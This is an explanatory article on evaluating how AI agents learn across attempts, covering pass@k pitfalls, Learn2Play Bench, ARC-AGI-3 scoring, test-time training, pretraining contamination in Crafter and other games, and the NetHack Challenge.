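Learning between attempts is better measured by comparing the agent with a control run, in which the same agent attempts the same tasks but has its memory wiped between attempts, than with a pass@k calculated from its average success rate. The calculated figure is unreliable because success rates differ between tasks. An agent that always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest averages 30% per attempt, but its pass@5 is 30%, not the 83% calculated from the average.

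Many harnesses stop once the agent succeeds at a task, so only the harder tasks remain for later attempts. To get an accurate curve of performance on the k-th attempt, the evaluator has to let the agent play every attempt, including those after a success.

Averaging over all attempts avoids the worst of the pass@k problem, but it blends the agent's initial ability with what it learned. In *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran agents through five rounds of the same tasks and reported the average. On simulated household chores, GPT-5-mini averaged 21.6% with no learning across attempts, 40.8% with its raw history, and 84.0% with the paper's method, which turns observations into rules and tests each rule before reusing it. These averages don't measure how much of the gain would carry over to chores the agent hadn't met. The paper partly addresses this by reporting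 that its method was already ahead on first attempts in most settings.

### Meta-learning over three attempts

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* introduces LaMer, a system built for this kind of repeated test. During training, an action gets credit for rewards in later attempts as well as the current one. A reward in the next attempt counts at 60% of its value, and one in the attempt after that at 36%, so the agent can be rewarded for early exploration that helps it later.

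The table gives success rates after one, two and three attempts for LaMer and for GiGPO, the strongest of the ordinary reinforcement-learning methods in the study. Both start from the same small language model, Qwen3-4B. Sokoban is a game about pushing boxes into place, and Webshop simulates an online store.

| Task and agent | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, GiGPO | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
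| Sokoban, LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper, GiGPO | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| MineSweeper, LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Webshop, GiGPO | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Webshop, LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

GiGPO does better than LaMer on two of the three tasks when one attempt is allowed, but with three attempts LaMer does better on all three tasks, by 12 to 19 points. The number of attempts an evaluator allows therefore partly determines which one wins.

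These figures are cumulative, and an agent stops once it succeeds, but they still show how well each agent recovers from failure. On MineSweeper, LaMer fails 55.9% of games on the first attempt and solves about 40% of those on the second. After a failed first attempt, GiGPO solves about 6% of games on the second.

That is good evidence that LaMer makes better use of extra attempts, but learning during the test may not explain all of the difference. LaMer also plays more varied sequences of moves than the ordinary agents, which raises a cumulative success rate even without memory. Wiping the trained agent's memory between attempts would separate the two effects.

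In the study, both methods had the same number of practice attempts per weight update. But LaMer took about twice as long to train, because its attempts at a task have to run one after another, while GiGPO's can run in parallel.

*Navigating the Cost-Performance Pareto Frontier of Test-Time LLM Agent Adaptation*, a study from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, compares methods that update an agent's context, external memory or weights, and measures the elapsed time each one spends adapting. It presents the results as a *Pareto frontier*, the agents that no other agent beats on both score and time. Adaptation helped most when a task called for better reasoning with knowledge the model already had, and much less when the model had to learn new facts from the adaptation data.

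That finding gives evaluators a reason to describe what there was to learn, as well as how long the agent had to learn it. Elapsed time depends on the hardware and on how many attempts run at once, so evaluators need to report both alongside it. Monetary cost is a separate question.

### Learn2Play Bench

Benchmarks designed around learning curves are fairly new. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, October 2026), one of the most informative, tested agents on 20 text games with invented rules that a model was unlikely to know beforehand. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and hard work does not. The agent has to discover this from the results of its actions.

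Agents get five attempts at each of 15 normal games and ten at each of five harder ones. Each agent plays three separate trials per game and keeps no memory between trials. Li and colleagues scale the scores so that 100 equals a reference score for the game, and then calculate four numbers:

- *Max* is the best score in each trial, averaged over the trials.
- *Mean* is the average over all attempts.
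- *Learning Gain* is the average of the last few attempts minus the average of the first few, using two at each end for five-attempt games and three for ten-attempt games.
- *Learning Slope* is the slope of a straight line fitted to the scores, in points per attempt.

Two hypothetical agents show how these differ. Agent A scores 20, 30, 50, 40 and 60. Agent B gets the same scores in the order 60, 40, 20, 50 and 30.

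| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 60 | 60 |
| Mean | 40 | 40 |
| Learning Gain | +25 | −10 |
| Learning Slope | +9 | −5 |
| Weighted average | 46 | 37 |

A and B have the same Max and Mean. The last row uses a measure from Lou and colleagues, who weight the first attempt by 1, the second by 2, and so on. A scores higher than B on it, but an agent that scored 60 every time would beat both without learning anything, so a weighted average needs a non-learning baseline for comparison. Memory can make an agent worse. On the three text adventures that Lou and colleagues used for training, Reflexion scored 0.173, while their non-learning baseline scored 0.195.

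Li and colleagues compared 11 models in OpenCode, a coding harness that lets a model save files and run programs. They also tested simpler harnesses that differ in what they keep between attempts.

| Agent | Max | Mean | Learning Gain | Learning Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 | +5.22 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max in OpenCode | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 | +6.30 |
| Claude Opus 5 with raw history | 60.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 | +2.87 |
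| Claude Opus 5 with no memory between attempts | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 | −1.08 |

Opus 5.5 had the highest scores in OpenCode, and Qwen 3.8 Max improved the most. Opus 5.5 is the better choice for someone who wants the model that ends up playing best. The result is weak evidence that Qwen is the better learner, because its lead in improvement is small and Opus 5.5 had less room to improve, with an average already ten points higher.

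The harness matters here too. Claude Opus 5, an older model than Opus 5.5, reached a Max of 81.8 and a Learning Gain of 27.1 in Claude Code, its developer's coding harness. It did better than every model in OpenCode on all four measures.

The last row of the table is the most useful for judging other benchmarks. The agent in that row remembered nothing between attempts and got slightly worse over time, but its Max was 17 points above its Mean, so the whole gap came from picking the best of several attempts.

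The same effect inflates the human scores. Li and colleagues report a top human Max of 84.3, higher than any agent's, but they got it by taking the best of 21 to 30 players in each game. The average player's Max was 43.6, lower than all but one of the models scored in OpenCode.

#### The same game again, or a new one

In ten of the games, the visible situation changes between attempts while the rules stay the same. For instance, an agent cooking for a fussy king gets a new menu each time. To measure how these changes affect learning, Li and colleagues also ran versions in which the same situation repeated. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.90 points per attempt when the situation repeated and by 2.23 when it changed. Opus 5 improved by 4.10 and 3.51 points, respectively.

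Much of what Sonnet learned apparently applied only to the particular situation. A weaker model, GPT-5 Mini, spent several attempts serving the king whatever dish was first on the menu, although he had rejected dishes in that position before. A learning curve on one repeated level can't show whether an agent has worked out a rule or memorised a list of moves.

#### Raw histories and summarised lessons

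Li and colleagues report that raw histories can support better learning than summarised lessons. With the model Kimi K3, the harness that only replayed past attempts led on Max, Learning Gain and Learning Slope, and tied for the best Mean. They argue that a summary can turn a guess into a rule, which the agent could reconsider if it had the full record. In one run of a gem-making game, another harness responded to a single failed combination by rewriting the agent's instructions to forbid a whole class of combinations the agent had never tried, including one that would have worked.

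The result depends on the model. With Opus 5, a method that processes the history led on each of the four measures, though the wins were split among three such methods. Averaged over the three models, raw history led on every measure except Max. Li and colleagues also say that the gem example doesn't show that summarising caused the difference in scores.

In other experiments, however, written notes worked better than raw records. LaMer solved 56.4% of Sokoban levels within three attempts when its memory held only written reflections, and 34.8% when it held only raw records. In a pilot study, Wang and colleagues found that strategies a model had derived from its history worked better than the history itself. LaMer's training rewards reflections that lead to success on the next attempt, which may explain why they were so useful. For now, evaluators have to test both notes and records to find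 out which suits a particular model.

### Action efficiency in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 measures learning without a series of practice attempts. Its score, *relative human action efficiency*, counts every action an agent takes in a game, including those it takes to find out what the controls do, so slow learners lose points.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives this formula for each level the agent completes:

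level score = (human actions / agent actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

If people need 20 actions and the agent needs 40, the ratio is one half, which is squared to give a score of 25%. If people need 10 and the agent needs 100, the score is 1%. Squaring penalizes extra actions more heavily. Without it, the first agent would score 50%.

Later levels count for more. The first has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on. In this invented game, the agent finishes four of the five levels.

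| Level | Human actions | Agent actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 115% (156% before the cap) | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | not completed | 0% | 5 |

Multiplying each score by its weight, adding the results and dividing by the total weight of 15 gives 48%. An agent that completes only the first four levels can score at most 10/15, or 67%, however quickly it plays them. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

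The ARC Prize Foundation's launch paper gives two different caps on level scores. The text sets the maximum at 115%, but the equation limits the ratio to 1.15 before squaring it, which allows 132%. As of November 2026, the documentation sets the maximum at 1.15, so 115% is the figure to use.

The documented rule and the equation can give the same agent different scores. Suppose an agent takes as many actions as people on levels 1 to 3, twice as many on level 4 and half as many on level 5. It scores 85% under the documented rule and 91% under the equation.

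ARC Prize has also changed the human baseline. It originally used the second-best person on each level and capped the level score at 100%. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this baseline was so strict that one unlucky early choice could dominate a player's score, and that a person could beat it easily on nearly every level and still finish below 100%. The baseline is now the median person, or the slower of the middle two when the number of people is even.

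This change makes the test easier. Suppose five people finish a level in 8, 10, 14, 18 and 25 actions, and an agent takes 20. Those 20 actions score 25% under the old baseline of 10 and 49% under the new baseline of 14. Comparing scores from before and after the change requires recalculating them with the same baseline.

The 1% example above may never occur in practice. To save money, the foundation stops an agent on any level once it has used five times the human number of actions, so the lowest score for a completed level is (1/5)², or 4%. Levels come in sequence, so an agent stopped on level 3 also loses its chance at levels 4 and 5, which carry more than half the weight. The foundation calls the limit's effect negligible because such slow play earns so little anyway, but that reasoning covers only the level where the agent is stopped.

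The score doesn't count computation between actions, so an agent that builds its own simulation of a game can rehearse a plan a thousand times in it, then carry the plan out in 20 counted actions. The score is therefore a good measure of how much an agent learns from each interaction with the game, but it doesn't measure how much computation that learning took.

### Test-time training on ARC puzzles

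Each puzzle in the first two editions of ARC has a few demonstration pairs, which are input grids with their correct outputs, and a test input whose output the solver has to produce. *Test-time training* updates a network's weights on the test puzzles' demonstration pairs before the network answers. Builders usually make extra pairs by rotating, flipping and recolouring the originals.

This can work very well. ARC Prize (2024) reported 47.5% on the first edition's semi-private puzzles for a team from MIT and Cornell, and the best contest entry that year reached 53.5% on the private ones. The winning entry of 2025 combined test-time training with synthetic puzzles and scored 24% on the harder second edition. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (2026) reports 60.4% on the first edition for a network that trained only on ARC data and then adapted to each test.

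According to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), the models of 2024 first trained on ARC-like puzzles and then did some extra tuning during the competition, while the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) trained from scratch on the competition's own puzzles. So for HRM, training and test-time learning are the same step.

That was easy to miss in HRM's headline result, a score of 41% on the first edition from about 1,000 training puzzles. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* points out that the training data included the demonstration pairs of the 400 test puzzles. It didn't include the answers, so this was not a leak. But HRM still scored 31% when ARC Prize trained it on those 400 puzzles alone, so most of its performance came from training on the test puzzles' demonstration pairs. HRM also identifies each puzzle by a code that it learns in training,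 so it can't attempt a puzzle that was missing from its training data.

A later dispute over a similar model shows why this needs its own label. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that trains on the demonstrations from all the test puzzles together. When it trained on one puzzle at a time, its score fell from 44% to 20%. Some of that drop may come from losing the public training puzzles as well as the other test puzzles, but the 44% still depends on training on many puzzles at once.

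The developer's earlier version also trained on the test inputs, which critics called "training on test". The developer replied that the phrase refers to training on the hidden outputs, which the model was never given, and that every ARC solver gets the inputs anyway. But the developer accepted that test-time training traditionally handles one task at a time, and removed the test inputs from the training.

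The developer is right that this isn't cheating, and the critics are right that it is a different test. A user who sends in one new puzzle at a time can't expect a score that required hundreds of test puzzles in advance. A results table should therefore mark whether an agent

- did not train on the test puzzles at all;
- trained on the demonstrations of one puzzle at a time;
- trained on the demonstrations of all the test puzzles together;
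- also trained on the test inputs.

Reports should list extra guesses separately from test-time training. N8python's *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints* lists a 50-million-parameter model at 9% on the first edition of ARC without test-time training and 47.75% with it. The higher score also used 128 transformed versions of each puzzle and allowed two answers, so we can't attribute the whole increase to test-time training.

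The labels are useful beyond ARC, because an agent can train on test tasks even when they come without demonstrations. TTRL, for example, has a model answer each test question many times and rewards it for agreeing with its own most common answer. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison on web-browsing tasks, TTRL scored 37.9%, against 25.0% for the same model without learning. Readers need to know which tasks the model trained on to interpret that gain, even though it received no correct answers.

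## Accounting for what a pretrained model already knows

Labels for test-time training cover only what happens once the test tasks are available. A language model's pretraining text may already have included the same game or very similar ones. Results tables rarely report this, though many report training steps and list zero for the language model.

In a well-known example, *SPRING* (Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2023) compares GPT-4 with reinforcement-learning agents on a survival game called Crafter. Its table lists zero training steps for both GPT-4 and a program that chooses actions at random. The random program has no prior knowledge, but GPT-4's zero means only that nobody adjusted its weights by having it play Crafter.

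A training step is one action in the game and its result, so the column counts only practice in that game and excludes the text a model was pretrained on. The count covers nearly all the experience of a network that starts from random weights, but almost none of a pretrained model's. A more accurate entry for GPT-4 would be "no steps in this game, pretraining unknown".

### Four kinds of prior exposure

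*General knowledge* is what a model would know even if the game didn't exist, such as that trees give wood and that people need to drink. *Knowledge of the particular game* comes from guides, source code or recorded play. *Lookalike training* uses tasks in the same style as the test, often made in bulk. *Exposure to the test items* means that the model's training data included the exact levels or puzzles, with or without their solutions.

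Lookalike training is the easiest of these to overlook, because the developer never has to see the test. The ARC Prize Foundation describes a simple method that works with its older puzzles. A model writes new puzzles, solves them, keeps the solutions that a checker confirms, trains on the reasoning behind those solutions, and repeats. Millions of such puzzles can cover a style so densely that little in a hidden test is new. Exposure to the test items themselves can be more blatant. To show this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on every public ARC-AGI-3 game by replaying recorded human play.

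Whether a comparison can accept each kind depends on its question.

| Prior exposure | Choosing a system to deploy | Testing adaptation to new games | Comparing learning methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Accept | Accept, but declare it | Accept only if every agent starts with it |
| Knowledge of the particular game | Accept if the system will have it in use | Exclude | Accept only if every agent gets it |
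| Lookalike training | Accept if the real work resembles the lookalikes | Exclude | Accept only if every method trains on the same tasks |
| Exposure to the test items | Accept only if the job consists of those items | Exclude | Exclude |

General knowledge and knowledge of a particular game overlap. Crafter imitates *Minecraft*, so a *Minecraft* guide can count as general knowledge and also be a fairly good guide to Crafter. An agent with a million steps of practice in Crafter has learned the game's rules by playing, while SPRING's agent learned them by reading, so their comparison was between two ways of acquiring the same kind of knowledge.

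### SPRING and Crafter

In Crafter, the player enters a newly generated world with 17 possible actions and 22 achievements, from collecting wood to mining a diamond. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the source text of the paper that introduced the game. The model selected the useful paragraphs and condensed them into notes on goals, actions and requirements. The strongest competing agent was DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning agent that learns to predict what will happen in a game and then trains on those predictions.

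| | SPRING with GPT-4 | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before playing | Pretraining, plus notes from the Crafter paper | Random weights |
| Practice in Crafter | None | 1 million steps |
| What it observes | Text listing the nearest object of each kind, the player's condition and belongings, for the last two moves | The game image |
| Reward | Not used | +1 for each new achievement, ±0.1 for each health point gained or lost |
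| Choosing a move | Nine fixed questions, the last of which asks for the action | The trained network |

The benchmark's designer set the million-step limit. That is about 3,000 games at 300 moves per game, roughly the length Wu and colleagues give as typical for their agent. GPT-4 played five games, at a cost of up to $270 each.

SPRING scored 27.3% and DreamerV3 14.5%. The total rewards were much closer, at 12.3 and 11.7, and the second gap is well within the spread between runs. The two measures disagree because of how Crafter's score combines the success rates s₁ to s₂₂, in per cent:

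score = exp( (1/22) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ) ) − 1

This formula strongly favours breadth. If there were only two achievements, an agent that got each in half its games would score 50%, while an agent that always got one and never the other would score 9%, although both would average one achievement per game. Reading about rare achievements therefore helps the score much more than the reward. GPT-4's headline lead of 88% is real on the benchmark's own measure, but it doesn't mean GPT-4 got 88% more done.

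Wu and colleagues also varied what GPT-4 could read. Its reward was 12.3 with the full notes, 8.2 with only the descriptions of actions, and 0.5 with no notes, which is below the random program's 2.1. When they deleted the rule that a wooden pickaxe requires a nearby crafting table, the reward dropped to 9.4, though the agent eventually discovered the rule by trial and error. The agent never placed a stone, an easy achievement that random play often reaches, because the paper hadn't presented that as useful. *SmartPlay* (2023), a benchmark that reused the notes, points out that they also omit how much wood a table needs and how much stone a furnace needs.

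The reward of 0.5 supports Wu and colleagues' claim that GPT-4 had not seen Crafter in training. They also note that OpenAI gave September 2021 as the end of the model's training data, but the Crafter paper came out that same month, so the dates alone are weak evidence. The comparison is good evidence that a capable model can use a written description of a game to play it. It is much weaker evidence that language models learn Crafter more efficiently than reinforcement learning does, since DreamerV3 did not have the paper.

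#### Where Crafter stands now

SPRING's lead depended heavily on the step limit. In *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*, Burchi and Timofte (2025) report that DreamerV3 scored 34.9% to 39.6%, depending on its size, after 10 million steps. Their own agent, EMERALD, reached 58.1% after the same number of steps and became the first to beat the human experts' 50.5%. Reinforcement learning no longer trails even under the original limit. In *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models*, Kim, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a score of 35.6% after 1 million steps in Craftax-classic, a faster version of the game.

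*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes a PPO agent that, after 10 billion steps, gets almost every achievement in each game and a diamond in 35% of games. PPO scored 4.6% in SPRING's table, but the newer agent trained for ten thousand times as many steps and received the game's contents as symbols instead of an image.

Language models have also improved, but their recent results use a different measure. Epoch AI's *BALROG*, a guide to a set of games for testing language models, explains that the benchmark's Crafter figure is the percentage of achievements reached. The models receive text observations and a list of valid actions. Human experts would get about 63% on that measure, against 50.5% on Crafter's own score, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. The table below counts achievements to put the agents on a common scale. EMERALD's figure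 is the sum of its published success rates, and the same calculation gives human experts 13.9.

| Agent | Declared practice in Crafter | Observation | Achievements out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | None | Text | 15.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | None | Text | 16.9 |
| EMERALD | 10 million steps | Image | 17.7 |
| ZeroHero, imitation only | Copied recorded play | Image | 9.0 |
| ZeroHero, 50 million steps | The same, plus its own play | Image | 18.5 |
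| ZeroHero, 1 billion steps | The same, plus its own play | Image | 19.2 |

*ZeroHero* (Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the ZeroHero rows and the November 2026 scores for the two language models. Its agent has only 12.6 million parameters, and the paper describes it as trained from scratch because its weights start out random. But before playing any games, the agent trained on about 4.4 million recorded moves by a pretrained language model, which had a text map of the surroundings that the agent lacks. "From scratch" is misleading about the agent's knowledge, since it presumably picked up some of that model's general knowledge from those moves.

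These rows also come from different test protocols, so a gap of one or two achievements doesn't show which agent is better. "None" also means something different for GPT-6 Astra than it did for GPT-4 in 2023. The Crafter paper and a lot of research on Crafter have been public for five years, and Astra's developer hasn't said whether they were in the training data.

### New games and changed rules

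The most direct precaution is to write new games, which is why Li and colleagues invented rules for Learn2Play Bench. The ARC Prize Foundation has a test for whether two of its games differ enough. If one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games are probably too similar.

A model can't have trained on guides or recorded play for a new game until someone publishes them. It still has general knowledge and whatever it learned from other games of the same type. Once the format is public, developers can also make similar games to train models on.

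Changing the rules of an existing game takes less work and allows comparison with the original. In *Mars*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2024) altered Crafter's terrain, its survival rules and the requirements for making things. A cow might attack, lava might be safe to walk on, or mining stone might produce diamonds. They tested DreamerV3, which trained separately in each world for a million steps, and a newer version of GPT-4 with several harnesses, including ReAct, which has the model write out its reasoning between actions. The table gives average rewards.

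| World | DreamerV3 | GPT-4 with ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Crafter | 11.5 | 7.7 |
| New terrain | 9.3 | 7.4 |
| New survival and crafting rules | 9.6 | 1.5 |
| All three changed | 5.1 | 0.7 |

DreamerV3 had no prior knowledge to lose, but its reward still fell by more than half when all three things changed, so that world is harder. GPT-4's column therefore doesn't measure only how much it relied on prior knowledge. The row with new survival and crafting rules is more informative, because DreamerV3 lost 17% of its reward there and GPT-4 lost 81%.

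Even that difference has more than one cause, since DreamerV3 could practise under the new rules and GPT-4 had only its recent moves to learn from. Tang and colleagues helped separate these causes by rerunning ReAct with the rules in the prompt. In the altered world, the reward rose from 1.5 to 4.9, so missing rules accounted for about half of the loss. In standard Crafter, it rose only from 7.7 to 7.9, so GPT-4 apparently already knew most of the standard rules, whether from text about Crafter or from common sense and *Minecraft*.

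Changing a world's rules can turn a pretrained model's prior knowledge from an advantage into a handicap, because a model that expects cows to be food has to unlearn that before it can learn the new rule. Testing an agent in a world designed to contradict its prior knowledge will therefore give too low an estimate of how well it would do without that knowledge.

### Renamed objects

An evaluator can also keep the rules and change only the words, so that "stone pickaxe" becomes "dax". The game is just as hard as before for an agent that starts from random weights and trains on the new labels. If a language model's score drops, the lost points must have depended on the original names. Invented words work better than swapped ones because calling wood "stone" gives the model a false clue instead of no clue.

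Renaming a game's items doesn't hide its structure, so a model may still recognise *Minecraft* from the chain in which each material makes a tool that extracts the next. A drop in score after renaming also doesn't show how much the model had relied on memorised facts about the game and how much on an ordinary understanding of what a pickaxe is for.

A model can recognise some tasks even when they contain no names to change. ARC puzzles reach a language model as grids of numbers, where each number stands for one of ten colours. The ARC Prize Foundation found that Gemini 3 used this colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't include it. The model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and later called 6 magenta, both of which are correct. Someone who knew the ten colours but had to guess the code would have a 1 in 90 chance of matching both numbers correctly.

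Gemini 3 could have learned the code from the public puzzles, software that displays them, or lookalikes, and the foundation leaves open whether the exposure was deliberate. The phrase is not evidence that the model had been exposed to the hidden test puzzles or their answers. A slip like this can reveal exposure to a benchmark, but the absence of slips doesn't rule it out, because a model can have learned a benchmark well and never mention it. Evaluators also can't look for slips unless the provider shows them the model's reasoning.

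### Famous and obscure pairs

A model that does well on a famous game because it has read about it should do worse on an obscure game of the same kind. Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues built this idea into *SPEEDRUNBENCH*, a benchmark of ten games. They measure how few frames, or screen updates, an agent needs to reach a goal, because the best models can now finish many games and a pass/fail score no longer separates them.

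The agents play in three settings. In the online setting, the agent looks at the screen and chooses its next action or a short series of actions. In the two offline settings, it submits a complete list of button presses, learns when or whether that run reached the goal, and tries again over 200 turns. In one offline setting the agent is given a working run to improve, and in the other it has to find one itself.

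Playing *Pokémon Blue* online, Claude Opus 5 reached the first gym badge in 160,021 frames, or about 44 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,474 frames and Grok 4.6 took 477,140. The human record is about 40,435 frames, roughly a quarter of Opus 5's time. So even the fastest model was slow at a game that people have documented in great detail. But the record holder had practiced a lot, so the ratio doesn't compare the model with a first-time human player.

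The benchmark pairs three famous games with open-source counterparts: *Super Mario Brothers* with *SuperTux*, *Mario Kart 64* with *TuxCart*, and *Pokémon* with *Tuxemon*. Fujinuma and colleagues analyse the last pair in the setting where agents improve a supplied run. The best agent shortened the *Pokémon* run by 24.4% but the *Tuxemon* run by only 5.9%. Four of the eleven models never reached the *Tuxemon* gym, while every model tested on *Pokémon* reached the badge at least once. They infer that the pretraining data includes popular games.

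They may well be, but this experiment is weak evidence for it, because the supplied runs were produced in different ways. The *Pokémon* run came from Opus 5's own online attempt, in which it twice lost its whole team and had to go back. Kimi K3 made much of its record improvement by avoiding one of those defeats. The *Tuxemon* run followed a scripted route, which may have had less obvious waste to remove. The order of the models also changed between the games, and Fujinuma and colleagues note that difficulty alone doesn't easily explain this. Luck might explain it, since each agent searched for improvements by trial and error.

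A fairer comparison would start both games from runs of similar quality. It would also include an agent with no pretraining, such as a plain search program, to measure how much harder the obscure game is. Prior knowledge would still help in the obscure game, *Tuxemon*, because it resembles *Pokémon* closely enough for much of the same advice to apply.

### Public and held-out sets

Keeping some tasks secret prevents a model from memorising them, but it does little to prevent gains from training on similar tasks if the secret tasks come from the same distribution as the public ones. The ARC Prize Foundation believes such training raised scores on its first two sets of puzzles, so it built the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 around different mechanics from the public ones. It also made most of the games hidden, with more than four for every public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks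 for every private one.

The public games are meant to show people the format, and ARC Prize leaves scores on them off its official leaderboard. The semi-private games go to the providers' computers, so ARC Prize requires the providers to agree not to retain the data. It also plans to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year in case some of the data leaks anyway. Very few people have access to the fully private games.

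An agent may do worse on a hidden set of games with different mechanics because it overfit to the public games or because the hidden games are harder. To separate these causes, an evaluator has to know how difficult each set is for an agent that has seen neither.

The two published descriptions of ARC-AGI-3 conflict on how hard the public games are. The April 2026 paper calls them "materially easier" than the private ones, while the later testing policy calls them harder than the semi-private ones. The policy doesn't explain the reversal. The paper may have reflected what the designers intended and the policy what they found, but that is a guess.

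The choice between these descriptions can reverse a conclusion. Suppose an agent scores 60% on the public games and 50% on the semi-private ones. If the public games are ten points easier, we would expect this gap from an agent with no prior exposure. If they are ten points harder, the agent should have scored about 40% on them, and prior exposure to the public games would be an obvious possible explanation for the extra twenty points.

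The same problem affects GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored higher on the public games than on the semi-private ones in the Standard harness. That order fits the April description but is the opposite of what the later one implies. If the later description is right, exposure to the public games, chance or an unusual pattern of strengths could each explain the result.

ARC Prize's checks for leaks also depend on which set has the higher scores. Under its policy, a narrowing gap between public and semi-private scores is a possible sign that the semi-private tasks are leaking. That makes sense when public scores are higher. If semi-private scores start out higher, a leak would raise them further and widen the gap. The gap also shrinks when an agent scores almost perfectly on both sets, and ARC Prize has measured GPT-6 Astra at 99.9% on the semi-private games.

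When ARC Prize chooses to verify a community entry, it accepts a new ARC-AGI-3 score if the public and semi-private results are within 15 points of each other. The limit is 10 points for ARC-AGI-1 and 3 for ARC-AGI-2. Because the limit applies in both directions, an entry could pass with a public score 14 points above its semi-private score, the opposite of what the policy predicts.

The safest comparison uses scores from a single set of games. An evaluator who has to compare across sets should first run some agents that can't have seen either set, such as models whose training ended before the public games came out. The difference between these agents' scores on the two sets estimates the difference in difficulty, though only for agents with similar strengths.

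### Whether prior knowledge should count

A reasonable objection to all these precautions is that knowledge is part of ability. A plumber who has repaired a thousand boilers is better at it as a result, and customers wouldn't want that experience subtracted. Wu and colleagues point out that reinforcement-learning agents also get human help, through rewards like Crafter's, which cover every achievement in the game.

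An evaluator also could not remove prior knowledge completely. ARC-AGI-3 removes more of it than most benchmarks do, but its designers still assume that players understand objects, simple geometry, basic physics and the idea that some things pursue goals. They chose these because people share them, which makes the comparison with human players meaningful. A test that assumed no prior knowledge would be hard to relate to anything people or machines do.

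The objection is right for anyone choosing a system to use. If a model plays a client's game well because it has read every guide to it, the client benefits, no matter who paid for the pretraining. The objection fails when the question is how an agent will handle something unfamiliar, because it won't have guides to draw on. A high score on a famous game then overstates how well the agent will do, and you can't tell by how much from the score alone.

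Exposure to the test items is different, because it can mislead the client as well. A company might test invoice software on 200 old invoices to find out how it will handle next month's. If the software has already trained on those 200 with their correct entries, its score is a poor guide to how it will handle new ones, however useful its general knowledge of invoices may be.

An evaluator who cares about both current usefulness and adaptation can run the same agents on the familiar game and an altered version, and publish both scores.

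## Accounting for hand-written rules and tuned harnesses

A language model's prior knowledge is stored in weights that nobody can read, while a symbolic program's is written by a person as code that anyone with a copy can inspect. It is harder to find out how much work the code took, how much of it applies to only one game, and which test tasks the programmer had already played. Language-model agents raise the same questions, because whoever builds a harness can write rules for a particular test into it.

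### The NetHack Challenge

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 that people can spend years learning. To win, a player has to get through about 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and "ascend". The game generates a new dungeon for each game, and death is permanent. A winning game can take hundreds of thousands of moves, and many players rely on guides written by other players.

*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest in which neural and symbolic agents competed on the full game of NetHack. Teams could use any method, with no limit on training or programming time. The organisers controlled only the test. Every agent used the same software interface and type of machine and played within a time limit, and each final submission played 4,096 games. The starting character rotated among the game's roles, which range from sturdy Valkyries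 to nearly helpless Tourists.

The organisers ranked agents by number of wins, then by median in-game score, then by mean score. There were four tracks: best overall, best with a neural network, best without one, and best from an academic or independent team. No agent won a game in over half a million attempts, so the median score decided the ranking.

Symbolic programs took the top three places overall. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, which Hambro and colleagues describe as only just above a beginner's.

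The rules didn't restrict how teams prepared, so preparation varied widely, and a median score doesn't reflect that work. Neural teams could start from two ready-made training programs, while symbolic teams wrote everything from scratch, often many thousands of lines of code. Kakao Brain, which placed second in the neural track, trained each of its networks for 10 billion steps.

### How AutoAscend works

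AutoAscend has a component that tracks the state of the game, a set of strategies, and a controller that switches between them.

The state tracker records what the screen no longer shows. NetHack displays one dungeon level at a time, so the tracker stores the layout and items of every level the agent has visited. It also stores the contents of the agent's bags, the age of each corpse and the number of times the agent has searched each square. It narrows down what an unidentified item can be from the price a shop charges for it, and what an unidentified wand can be from the effect of engraving with it.

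A strategy is a routine for one kind of behaviour, such as exploring a level or solving a puzzle map, and usually takes many moves. In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) studied the code and found eleven main strategies, which share smaller routines. The combat strategy limits the agent to 34 choices. The agent can move, strike, shoot or zap a wand in any of eight directions, wait, or write "Elbereth", a word that keeps weaker monsters away. A formula scores each option, and the agent takes the one with the highest score. The programmers worked out the damage calculations from NetHack's source code and the players' wiki.

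The agent follows three rules for food. It eats fresh, safe corpses until it is full. If there are none and it is hungry, it eats the rations it carries. If it is fainting, it prays, but only if at least 500 turns have passed since its last prayer. The team credits these rules with a significant improvement, especially for characters who are bad at fighting.

The controller checks the game state at every step and selects which strategy to run. If a monster appears while the agent is exploring, the combat strategy takes over. If the agent's health then gets dangerously low, emergency healing interrupts combat.

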